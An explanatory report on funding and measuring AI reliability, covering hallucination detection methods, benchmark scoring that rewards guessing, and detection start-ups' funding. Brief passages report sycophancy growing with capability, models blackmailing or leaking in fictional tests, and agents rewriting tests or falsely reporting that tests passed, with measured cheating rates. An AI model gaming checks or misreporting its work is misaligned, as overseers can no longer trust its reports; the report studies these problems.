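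Insurers have begun to sell cover for ordinary errors too. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for businesses that face legal claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. Such a policy requires an agreed measure of how well the tool should perform, so demand for insurance can create demand for better tests. Other insurers are limiting their cover. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A large company without cover has more reason to prevent errors, but one with too little money to pay damages may not change its behaviour.

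### Why companies undersupply exploratory safety research

Exploratory research tends to fail several of the conditions. Suppose an interpretability project would cost $30 million and its published results would be worth $10 million to each of eight AI companies. The companies would gain $80 million in total, but no single company would pay for the project. Keeping the results secret would not help, because the company that paid would still gain only $10 million. The project may also take years, with no agreed measure of progress.

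Trout argues that AI companies provide too little safety research for this reason, and also because the research has high upfront costs and the race for market share favours other spending. The argument resembles the earlier models in which inventors crowd into popular problems and fail to capture the full value of their work.

Safety research gets less funding than capability research, and the reason must be that the company paying for it keeps less of the benefit. A company can sell access to a better model right away, but it may have nothing new to sell after learning a little more about how its model reasons. Spillovers alone cannot explain the gap, because capability research spills over too. Google published the transformer and its competitors built their businesses on it, yet companies still spend enormous sums on better models.

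Large companies also have reasons to pay despite the spillovers. In Tsoy's model, a provider's return on safety work grows with its number of customers, so a company with thousands of customers keeps more of the benefit than a small one. Trout adds that AI companies share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole nuclear industry, and a comparable AI disaster could hurt every developer. Each company therefore has reason to help its rivals avoid one, but also to let others pay for that help.

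The argument that reliability research is underfunded is therefore sound for work that is slow, hard to measure and useful to everyone, but much weaker for work that quickly improves a company's own product. Nobody has measured the size of the shortfall, and doing so would require estimating what the unfunded research would have found.

### Whether commercial progress fixes reliability anyway

If more capable models were automatically more reliable, the shortage would matter less, because companies would solve the problem while competing to build better products. Ren and colleagues tested part of this claim. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and extracted a single factor that explained about 71% of the variation. They used this factor as a capability score and compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on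 each safety test.

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety test | What a better score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long texts | 89% |
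| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81% |
| Calibration error | Confidence closer to accuracy | 20% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −67% |

More capable models repeated fewer misconceptions, so a funder looking for neglected problems would have reason to leave that one to the market. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so waiting for better models to fix it would have been a bad plan. The calibration figure compares models by their accuracy on the same questions instead of by the capability score.

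Ren and colleagues also conclude from the high correlations that a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The Brier score, a common measure of confidence, shows how the choice of metric can allow this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.10. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of more than 95% between Brier scores and accuracy, so a company that reported only the Brier score could seem to have improved calibration when it had only improved accuracy.

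Later results are also mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Wang and colleagues compared models' combined scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Models with higher scores completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models), but they were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour).

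When Wang and colleagues expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and they could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. Another correlation they measured, between two safety benchmarks, weakened from −0.64 with seven models to almost zero with 18. Ren's sample of 26 models is also fairly small, so the exact percentages in the table are less reliable than the contrast between its top and bottom rows.

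Rabanser and colleagues ran the most direct test of reliability over time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on agent tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose.

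Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, because a user can plan around either result. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke the customer-service desk's rules much less often and were noticeably better calibrated, which suggests that developers had worked on both. But consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

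The overall score may overstate the newer models' reliability, because a third of it is a Brier score, which Ren and colleagues showed tends to improve with accuracy. The measured progress also depends on the quality of the test. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and agents seemed better calibrated once Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, because a faulty answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and models released after mid-2026 may do better.

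Commercial progress has been least consistent in helping users identify wrong answers. On τ-bench, newer models' confidence generally separated successes from failures better than older models' did. On the more open-ended tasks in GAIA, this separation did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. An agent that states 80% confidence every time and is right four times out of five is well calibrated on average, but its confidence gives a user no way to pick out the failures.

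## How well defined hallucination detection is

The term "hallucination detection" covers three tasks, and a detector can do well at one and badly at another. Suppose a model summarises a company's annual report and writes that revenue rose by 7%. A detector could check whether the report gives that figure, whether revenue did rise by 7%, or whether the model had any basis for the number.

A summary can match the report it summarizes and still be false if that report contains a misprint. If the model adds a true fact from elsewhere, the summary is true but the report doesn't support it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call agreement with the supplied text "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality".

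Success is most clearly defined for faithfulness, because a summary can be judged using only the text it summarizes. Researchers have built many tests of faithfulness but have not settled on one. Some tests grade a whole answer, while others grade each claim, sentence or word. Tests also differ in how they treat harmless additions. The benchmark FaithBench labels benign hallucinations separately, while a yes-or-no benchmark has to count them as either errors or correct answers.

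SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, is the closest thing to an agreed test of factuality. It doesn't cover long answers, where the score depends on how the grader splits the text into claims, and it doesn't reliably measure accuracy on facts that change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

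Nobody can observe directly whether a model knows something, but researchers can ask it about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, in prompts that allowed "NA" as an answer. About a third of the answers classified the imaginary microbe, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the full-sized GPT-5, so size alone does not explain the range. A model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score, so the test is only useful alongside questions about real species. There is no agreed test of whether a model knows the answers to those questions, because a right answer may be a lucky guess.

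### How detectors work

The most direct method is to compare an answer with sources. A program splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a model to assess whether the evidence supports it. This can catch an error that the answering model makes every time. It works less well when the answer combines several facts. In Full Fact's test, Gemini calculated how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026 by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total. The subtraction was correct, but the total included 1 August. A checker could have found both starting figures in official statistics and still missed the mistake.

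Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, because a model that is making something up will often give a different answer each time. Researchers only have to pay for the extra answers and can use the method without sources or access to the model's workings.

Developers with access to a model's internal signals, such as the probability it gave each word, can also use those. Some train a probe, a small classifier that learns which patterns of internal activity go with wrong answers. Probes take little compute to run, but Belikova and Rykov point out that they often work only for one version of one model. A business that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal signals. Some probes can run on a separate open model that reads the same text, but they pick up that model's signals rather than those of the model that wrote the answer.

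Finally, a second model can judge the answer, given the question and sometimes source documents. This method works on any text from any model, but a judge that learned the same misconception as the model it is checking will mark the error as correct.

### Semantic entropy by hand

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method of comparing repeated answers. They look for confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. Their simplest version has four steps:

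1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, *p*.
4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are: −Σ *p* ln *p*.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and five answers say 1931, three say 1932 and two say 1934. The entropy is:

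−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give an entropy of 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and ten with the same meaning would give 0. The user chooses a threshold and distrusts any answer whose entropy is above it. But if the model learned the wrong year in training and repeats it ten times, the entropy is also 0, and the method misses the error. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic ones like this.

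Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using 400 questions from each of five datasets. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes when given them. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, so it put about one in five of these pairs in the wrong order. Entropy calculated on the wording instead of the meaning scored 0.69. A simple probe also scored 0.69, and it did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

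Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When some answers gave a full date and others only the year, the method treated them as different and raised a false alarm. The research group, OATML, estimates in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the method takes about ten times the compute of a single answer. The group later developed a probe that estimates semantic entropy with less compute, which The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes.

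### Why detector scores are hard to compare

DARPA could run its speech recognition contests because every team agreed to be scored on the number of words it got right. Hallucination detection has no such shared measure. Belikova and Rykov scored a single detector's output against labels at the level of characters, words, names and sentences, using the usual formula for each, and got results ranging from 0.27 to 1.00.

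People disagree about where an error begins and ends, too. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model answers in which several people had marked the false parts, and compared each person's marks with those of the majority of the others. The average F1 score was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap counted. Belikova and Rykov propose an additional metric that accepts any mark inside the region people chose, but they show that a detector can get a perfect score on it by marking one character in each region, which covers about 3% of the false text.

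Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made in ordinary use, while others deliberately insert false statements. A detector may learn to recognise the inserted statements but miss natural mistakes.

According to *HalluScan* (2026), buyers can hardly tell from published studies which detector is best for their model and subject. *OpenHalDet* (2026) addresses this by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same rules. If customers adopted such a test, a start-up could use it to prove that its detector was better than a rival's, whereas now it can choose a benchmark on which it does well.

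### Why models guess

Detectors would matter less if models responded "I don't know" when they lacked the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why models often guess instead.

The problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. Roughly:

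error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting valid statements from random errors

An obscure person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and there is no pattern from which a model could learn the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct. A finished product can avoid hallucinating entirely if it looks up questions in a database and replies "I don't know" when it finds no answer.

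Later training could teach a model to reply that way more often, but the usual scoring rule discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. If each error costs 3 points, the same guess earns:

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

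With a penalty of *L* for a wrong answer, abstaining gives a better expected score than guessing unless the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how this scoring can favour the less reliable of two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. O4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer subtracted one point, it would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

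Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

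The argument shows that the scoring rule rewards guessing, but not how much hallucination the rule causes. OpenAI released a model that declined half of SimpleQA's questions while most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so benchmarks don't force developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could pass their test and still guess in everyday conversation.

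### Whether benchmarks have changed

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and does not penalise a refusal. It is now one of nine tests in the company's main ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the test's accuracy score makes up 10% of the index and its score for avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%.

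The weight given to hallucination is enough to make wild guessing a losing strategy on this test. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 60% right and 10% wrong, and declines 30%. Its hallucination rate is 25%, so it earns 6 of 10 points for accuracy and 3.75 of 5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 9.75 out of 15. If it instead guesses on the questions it had declined and gets 20% of them right, its accuracy rises to 66%. But its hallucination rate rises to 100%, because every question it doesn't get right is now a wrong answer, and its total falls to 6.6 points.

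Artificial Analysis has also changed its version of a benchmark for legal work so that an agent gets no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%.

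These changes are only partial. Even in the new index, accuracy has twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations.

### How often the 2026 models hallucinate

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. Carbon had the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 ranks above Carbon unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than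 about half the credit for a right one.

A year earlier, the best net score was 13 and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more than the difference in scores suggests. The test measures what models can recall, so a product that searches the web may do better.

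Kalai and colleagues tested a simple detector on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results as shares of all questions, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
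|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined a third of the questions. Every model also lost correct answers, so a company that added the check would drop in a ranking based on accuracy. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. Without the check, the models were still badly overconfident. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by refusing every question.

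Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept wrong answers. The four companies have since released newer models, but the ones tested are much closer to current products than those in many detector studies. *HalluGuard* (2026), for example, evaluates its detector on nine open models, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and three versions of Llama 2.

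### From a good score to a useful product

A detector that does well in the laboratory can still be annoying to use. Suppose a company's model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

- correct flags: 80% of 50 = 40
- false alarms: 10% of 950 = 95
- share of flags that are correct: 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%

Staff have to check 135 flagged answers to find 40 errors, and the detector misses another ten. Its AUROC, calculated at that one threshold, is 0.85, which is higher than the average for semantic entropy. A law firm might gladly check 135 citations to remove 40 invented ones, but a shop that wants to answer customers instantly probably would not accept that much checking.

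The problem gets worse as models improve. If only ten of the 1,000 answers are false, the same detector finds eight of them and raises 99 false alarms, so only 7% of its flags are correct. Its AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on how common errors are. Staff who find nothing wrong in 13 of every 14 flagged answers may stop checking them.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro show the same effect. The check withheld about 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, so roughly two-thirds of the answers it withheld were wrong. But SimpleQA is hard enough that 28% of the model's original answers were wrong. If the check worked equally well in a product where 5% of answers were wrong, only about one in five of the answers it withheld would be wrong.

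A detector's accuracy varies with the questions and the model, so a single benchmark makes hallucination detection look better defined than it is. Buyers therefore need to test a detector on their own questions, with their own model, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### When the false statement is about the agent's own work

Better models make fewer errors on short factual questions, but people also trust them with longer tasks. Some of the most damaging false statements are now about the model's own work, such as when an agent reports that all the tests passed although two had failed. Belikova and Rykov warn that one such statement can spread because other agents may store it or act on it.

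Checking the agent's report is partly a faithfulness problem, with the record of its commands as the source document. If the agent reports that every test passed but the record shows two failures, a detector can easily catch the lie or mistake. Detection is much harder if the agent rewrote the tests so that they would pass, because the record then matches the report. Semantic entropy is not much help either, since running a six-hour job ten times takes 60 hours of computing, and an agent that has learned to cheat may cheat in every run.

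In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published results on how often agents pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, over 25 scenarios. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Even at 4.1%, an agent with 50 such opportunities a day would cheat about twice a day.

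Cheating differs from misreporting because an agent can cheat and admit it, or do honest work and describe it wrongly. To measure false reports directly, a tester would have to compare what the agent did with what it told the user. For a long job, finding out what the agent did may take an expert hours, whereas a grader can mark a SimpleQA answer in seconds.

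## Who pays for hallucination detection

Between December 2024 and September 2026, six young companies that promise to catch or prevent hallucinations announced about $171 million in funding. Scaled Cognition raised $100 million of that. It has built a new kind of model that it says will not give a wrong answer, and it doesn't sell a detector (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*).

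AIMon, Probably and Resect sell or plan to sell products that check a model's answers. AIMon trained a model to evaluate other models' output (SiliconANGLE, *AIMon raises $2.3M to combat AI hallucinations*, 2024). Probably uses conventional software that compares answers with the dataset they came from and rejects any that don't match (The Next Web, *This a16z-backed startup says the fix for AI errors*). SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) reports that Resect has released two fact-checking models and is developing tools that examine a model's internal workings to stop errors before they reach the answer.

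Hirundo alters trained models to remove false, biased or confidential material, according to SecurityWeek's *Hirundo Raises $8 Million to Eliminate AI’s Bad Behavior*. USC Viterbi's *Startup raises $8M to try to make AI forget bad data* (2025) dates Hirundo's funding to June 2025. Pramaana Labs uses formal verification, which proves mathematically that an output follows stated rules, according to Parsers VC's *Pramaana Labs Secures $27M for Verifiable AI* (2026).

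| Date | Company | Round | Lead investors | Method | What it sells | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | AIMon | $2.3m | Bessemer, Tidal | Detector model | Monitoring for developers and compliance teams | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2025 | Hirundo | $8m | Maverick Ventures Israel | Altering trained models | Platform for correcting models | SecurityWeek |
| June 2026 | Probably | $9m | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel | Software check against data | Data-analysis agent | The Next Web |
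| June 2026 | Pramaana Labs | $27m | Khosla | Formal verification | Verified AI for tax, health care and finance | Parsers VC |
| June 2026 | Scaled Cognition | $100m | Khosla | New model design | Model and agent platform for large companies | Dina |
| Sept 2026 | Resect | $25m | Unnamed private-equity investors | Inspecting a model's internal activity | Planned open-source tools and audit product | SiliconANGLE |

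The companies that check answers together raised $36.3 million, about a fifth of the total. Announced funding for all six companies rose from $2.3 million in 2024 to $8 million in 2025 and $161 million in 2026. Six companies are too few to establish a trend, and the list probably misses some small rounds, but the increase came as investors put record sums into AI. The 2026 rounds equal about 0.03% of the $495.5 billion in AI company funding that CB Insights counted in the first nine months of that year.

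Some of these products are cheap to build, so small rounds don't necessarily mean investors are wary. Resect's smaller fact-checking model has 600 million parameters, and Probably's tool runs on a desktop computer. All four 2026 rounds were also well above that year's median venture deal of $3.4 million.

### Company claims and public tests

Most of the performance figures come from the companies themselves. Patronus AI, an older start-up, released a detector called Lynx in 2024 and reported that it was 8.3% more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o at finding medical errors. AIMon then said its own detector was 7.8% better than Lynx. SiliconANGLE notes that AIMon's figure comes from its own benchmarks, so a buyer can't combine the two numbers to compare AIMon's detector with GPT-4o.

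Resect used a public test, LLM-AggreFact, in which a detector decides whether a source text supports a claim. The company reports an average score of 72.3% for its smaller model, an improvement of 7.4% over Qwen3, the open model it started from. Anyone can download the model and repeat the test. But the score is for a fact-checker that reads text. It is little evidence of how well the planned product would work, because that product is supposed to find errors inside the model that makes them.

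The Next Web points out that Probably's 99.99% accuracy figure is a goal and that its product is a public preview, at version 0.1. Hirundo says it can remove unwanted behaviour without harming a model's other abilities. When it announced its funding, its method worked on open models but not yet on the closed ones that many businesses rent.

Scaled Cognition's chief executive, Dan Roth, says AI systems must be "provably reliable", according to PYMNTS's *Scaled Cognition Raises $100 Million to Address AI Hallucinations* (2026). Large banks, insurers, and health care and telecoms companies already use the company's model. This is evidence of demand, but other buyers can't tell from it how often the model is wrong.

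Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a company's documents, has been more open about the limits of detection. It has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023 using its own detector, so any error in the detector can distort the ranking. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues), a published paper by Vectara researchers and co-authors, discusses such limitations and presents another way to measure faithfulness. By contrast, Vectara's claim, reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), that its Hallucination Corrector reduced hallucination rates to about 0.9% rests on the company's own initial testing.

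### What nearby products have raised

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has raised $207 million, more than all six hallucination companies together and nearly six times what the three answer-checking companies raised. It announced a $7 million seed round, then a $50 million round (*Announcing our $50M Series A*), and then a $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, February 2026). Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round, and Anthropic invested in it, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025).

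Some of Goodfire's money pays for work on hallucinations. The company says it halved one model's hallucinations by using interpretability to guide training. It also sells the same tools for scientific discovery, and reports that they helped identify a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease. Investors may therefore value interpretability for its range of uses, even though researchers have no agreed test of whether they understand a model.

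Companies that evaluate or supervise AI have raised about as much as the smaller hallucination-detection companies. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks such as legal research, raised $40 million in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Geordie AI raised $30 million for software that oversees a company's agents (Kahn 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). White Circle, which tries to stop models from misbehaving at work, raised $11 million (Nolan 2026, *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*). &Truth raised a larger sum, $70 million in its first round, to produce machine-checked proofs that code is safe, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

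AI security companies protect models from attackers, such as people who hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. HiddenLayer raised $50 million in 2023. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 and announced it in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026).

Larger security firms have also paid high prices for such companies. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. It did not disclose the price, but Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites a press estimate of about $500 million. Check Point paid $190 million, net of cash, for Lakera, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point Announces Trio of Acquisitions Amid Solid 2025 Earnings Beat*. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* had earlier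 given a much higher estimate.

When a start-up is sold, the buyer's money goes to the previous shareholders rather than to research, so sale prices are not comparable with funding rounds. Sale prices still matter to venture funds, because a fund that backs an AI security start-up can point to several established security firms that have bought such companies.

### What became of the earlier companies

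Galileo, founded in 2021, had raised $68.1 million, according to Claw Times. In April 2026 the network equipment maker Cisco announced that it would buy the company and add its technology to Splunk, Cisco's software for monitoring computer systems. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* reports that Cisco did not disclose the price. Cisco has since completed the purchase, and Galileo's product is now called Splunk Agent Observability.

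Three MIT computer science PhDs founded Cleanlab, another start-up, in 2021. It raised $30 million to find errors in datasets and score how much users could trust a model's answers. Handshake, which supplies AI companies with training data, bought it in January 2026. Cleanlab had more than 30 employees at its peak, and Handshake took on nine, according to TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*.

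Cleanlab left although its customers' problem was still unsolved. In a letter about the sale, its chief executive told them that reliability was still their biggest difficulty with AI and was "only getting worse" (Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*). Northcutt argues that better training data will address the problem at its source, and mentions that Handshake's data business reached $100 million in annualised revenue within seven months. That growth suggests AI companies were paying readily for training data.

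Patronus AI has made a similar move without being sold. It now builds simulated software environments in which agents practise long tasks, a change that its investor Notable Capital describes as "From evals to environments". In June 2026 it raised $50 million for this work, bringing its total to $70 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026). Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence* says simulations will define the next phase of model training.

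Vectara remains independent. It gives away one version of its detector and includes a better one in its paid platform. The free version had more than 100,000 downloads by April 2024, according to the company profile that accompanies Mendelevitch (2025), in *Enterprise Deep Research*. Its recent products go well beyond detection. Vectara's *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents* describes a model for chip engineers. New customers in 2026 include the chip companies Sandisk and Altera.

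None of these four companies now depends mainly on selling hallucination detection. Cleanlab's researchers and Patronus have moved from checking finished answers to improving how models learn, work whose natural customers are the companies that train models.

### What happens to research after a sale

Research that a company has already published remains available after the company is sold. Cleanlab's open-source package, which has been downloaded more than a million times, is still free and now has a more permissive licence. Its users can keep adapting the code even if Handshake stops maintaining it.

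The new owner decides what the researchers work on next. Cleanlab's team now studies how to produce data for the largest AI models. If the results go only to paying AI companies, fewer outsiders will benefit from them than from the free package. Galileo developed Luna-2, a family of small, cheap models for evaluating AI output. Lin writes in *Splunk Observability + Galileo* that these models are now part of a Cisco product that blocks hallucinations, attacks and data leaks in under 200 milliseconds. More people may now benefit from the method, but Cisco has little reason to publish improvements that would help rival monitoring products.

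A sale probably threatens public tests more than published papers, because someone has to keep correcting a benchmark's faulty questions, adding new models and replacing questions that have become too easy. A company that starts selling to AI developers may also hesitate to publish a ranking that embarrasses one of them.

An owner with more money can also expand research. Check Point said it would turn Lakera's Zurich office into its global research and development centre for AI security. Finding out which effect is more common would require comparing what the same researchers published before and after a sale, and comparing them with researchers at similar companies that stayed independent.

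### AI companies, customers and grants

AI companies probably spend more on addressing hallucinations than these start-ups do, though none publishes the amount. PYMNTS cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that leading developers had begun training models to say "I don't know" instead of making up an answer. Developers record the cost of this work as ordinary model training.

AI companies and their staff also support outside firms. Anthropic has a stake in Goodfire, senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have backed White Circle, and Patronus lists leaders from AI labs among its investors. Developers use Gray Swan's tests before they release models, and 11 recent system cards cite the company.

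Businesses that deploy models pay for detection through software subscriptions and staff who check answers. The staff may cost more than the software. In the earlier worked example, a detector flagged 135 answers in every 1,000. If each check takes five minutes and an hour of staff time costs $40, the checks cost $450 per 1,000 answers. A bank whose model gave a million answers a month would spend $5.4 million a year on checks, more than twice AIMon's whole funding round. Such a bank would gain a lot from a detector with fewer false alarms, but its current spending would not appear in any count of reliability research.

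Software companies that sell to these businesses have invested too. The monitoring company Datadog invested in Patronus, and Salesforce's venture arm backed Goodfire. The data company Snowflake invested in Gray Swan and built Gray Swan's protection into its own platform. These investors can gain from better products even if their shares never pay off.

Grants are smaller but began earlier. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gave about $255,000 to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, for work on making AI predictable and detecting its failures. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Stanford about $1.3 million for four years of research by Liang and three graduate students. Possible topics included calibration and models that account for their own uncertainty. The British government also supported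 the Oxford research on semantic entropy through a fellowship held by Yarin Gal, who leads the group.

The two Stanford grants total less than AIMon's round, but they paid for research rather than sales. They funded work on when a model is likely to be wrong, a broader problem than hallucination, before ChatGPT and most of today's hallucination benchmarks existed.

### Whether a clear definition attracts money

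Being well defined seems to attract some money to hallucination detection, mostly for products, but less than vaguer problems have attracted.

Most of the start-up funding came in 2026, after the release of benchmarks such as Vectara's ranking (2023) and OpenAI's SimpleQA (October 2024). But it also came after ChatGPT's success and the first court cases over invented citations, so the timing doesn't show how much of it was due to better tests and how much to growing use. Companies that already had venture funding also built some of the tests, including Vectara's ranking.

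The comparison with interpretability suggests that having a clearly defined problem doesn't determine how much funding a company gets. Goodfire raised far more than the detection companies for a problem with no agreed measure of success, and the neolabs raised billions with even less to measure. Large rounds seem to go to companies that might change how people build AI, whereas even a perfect detector would be an addition to somebody else's model. Scaled Cognition also presents itself as a company that might change how AI is built.

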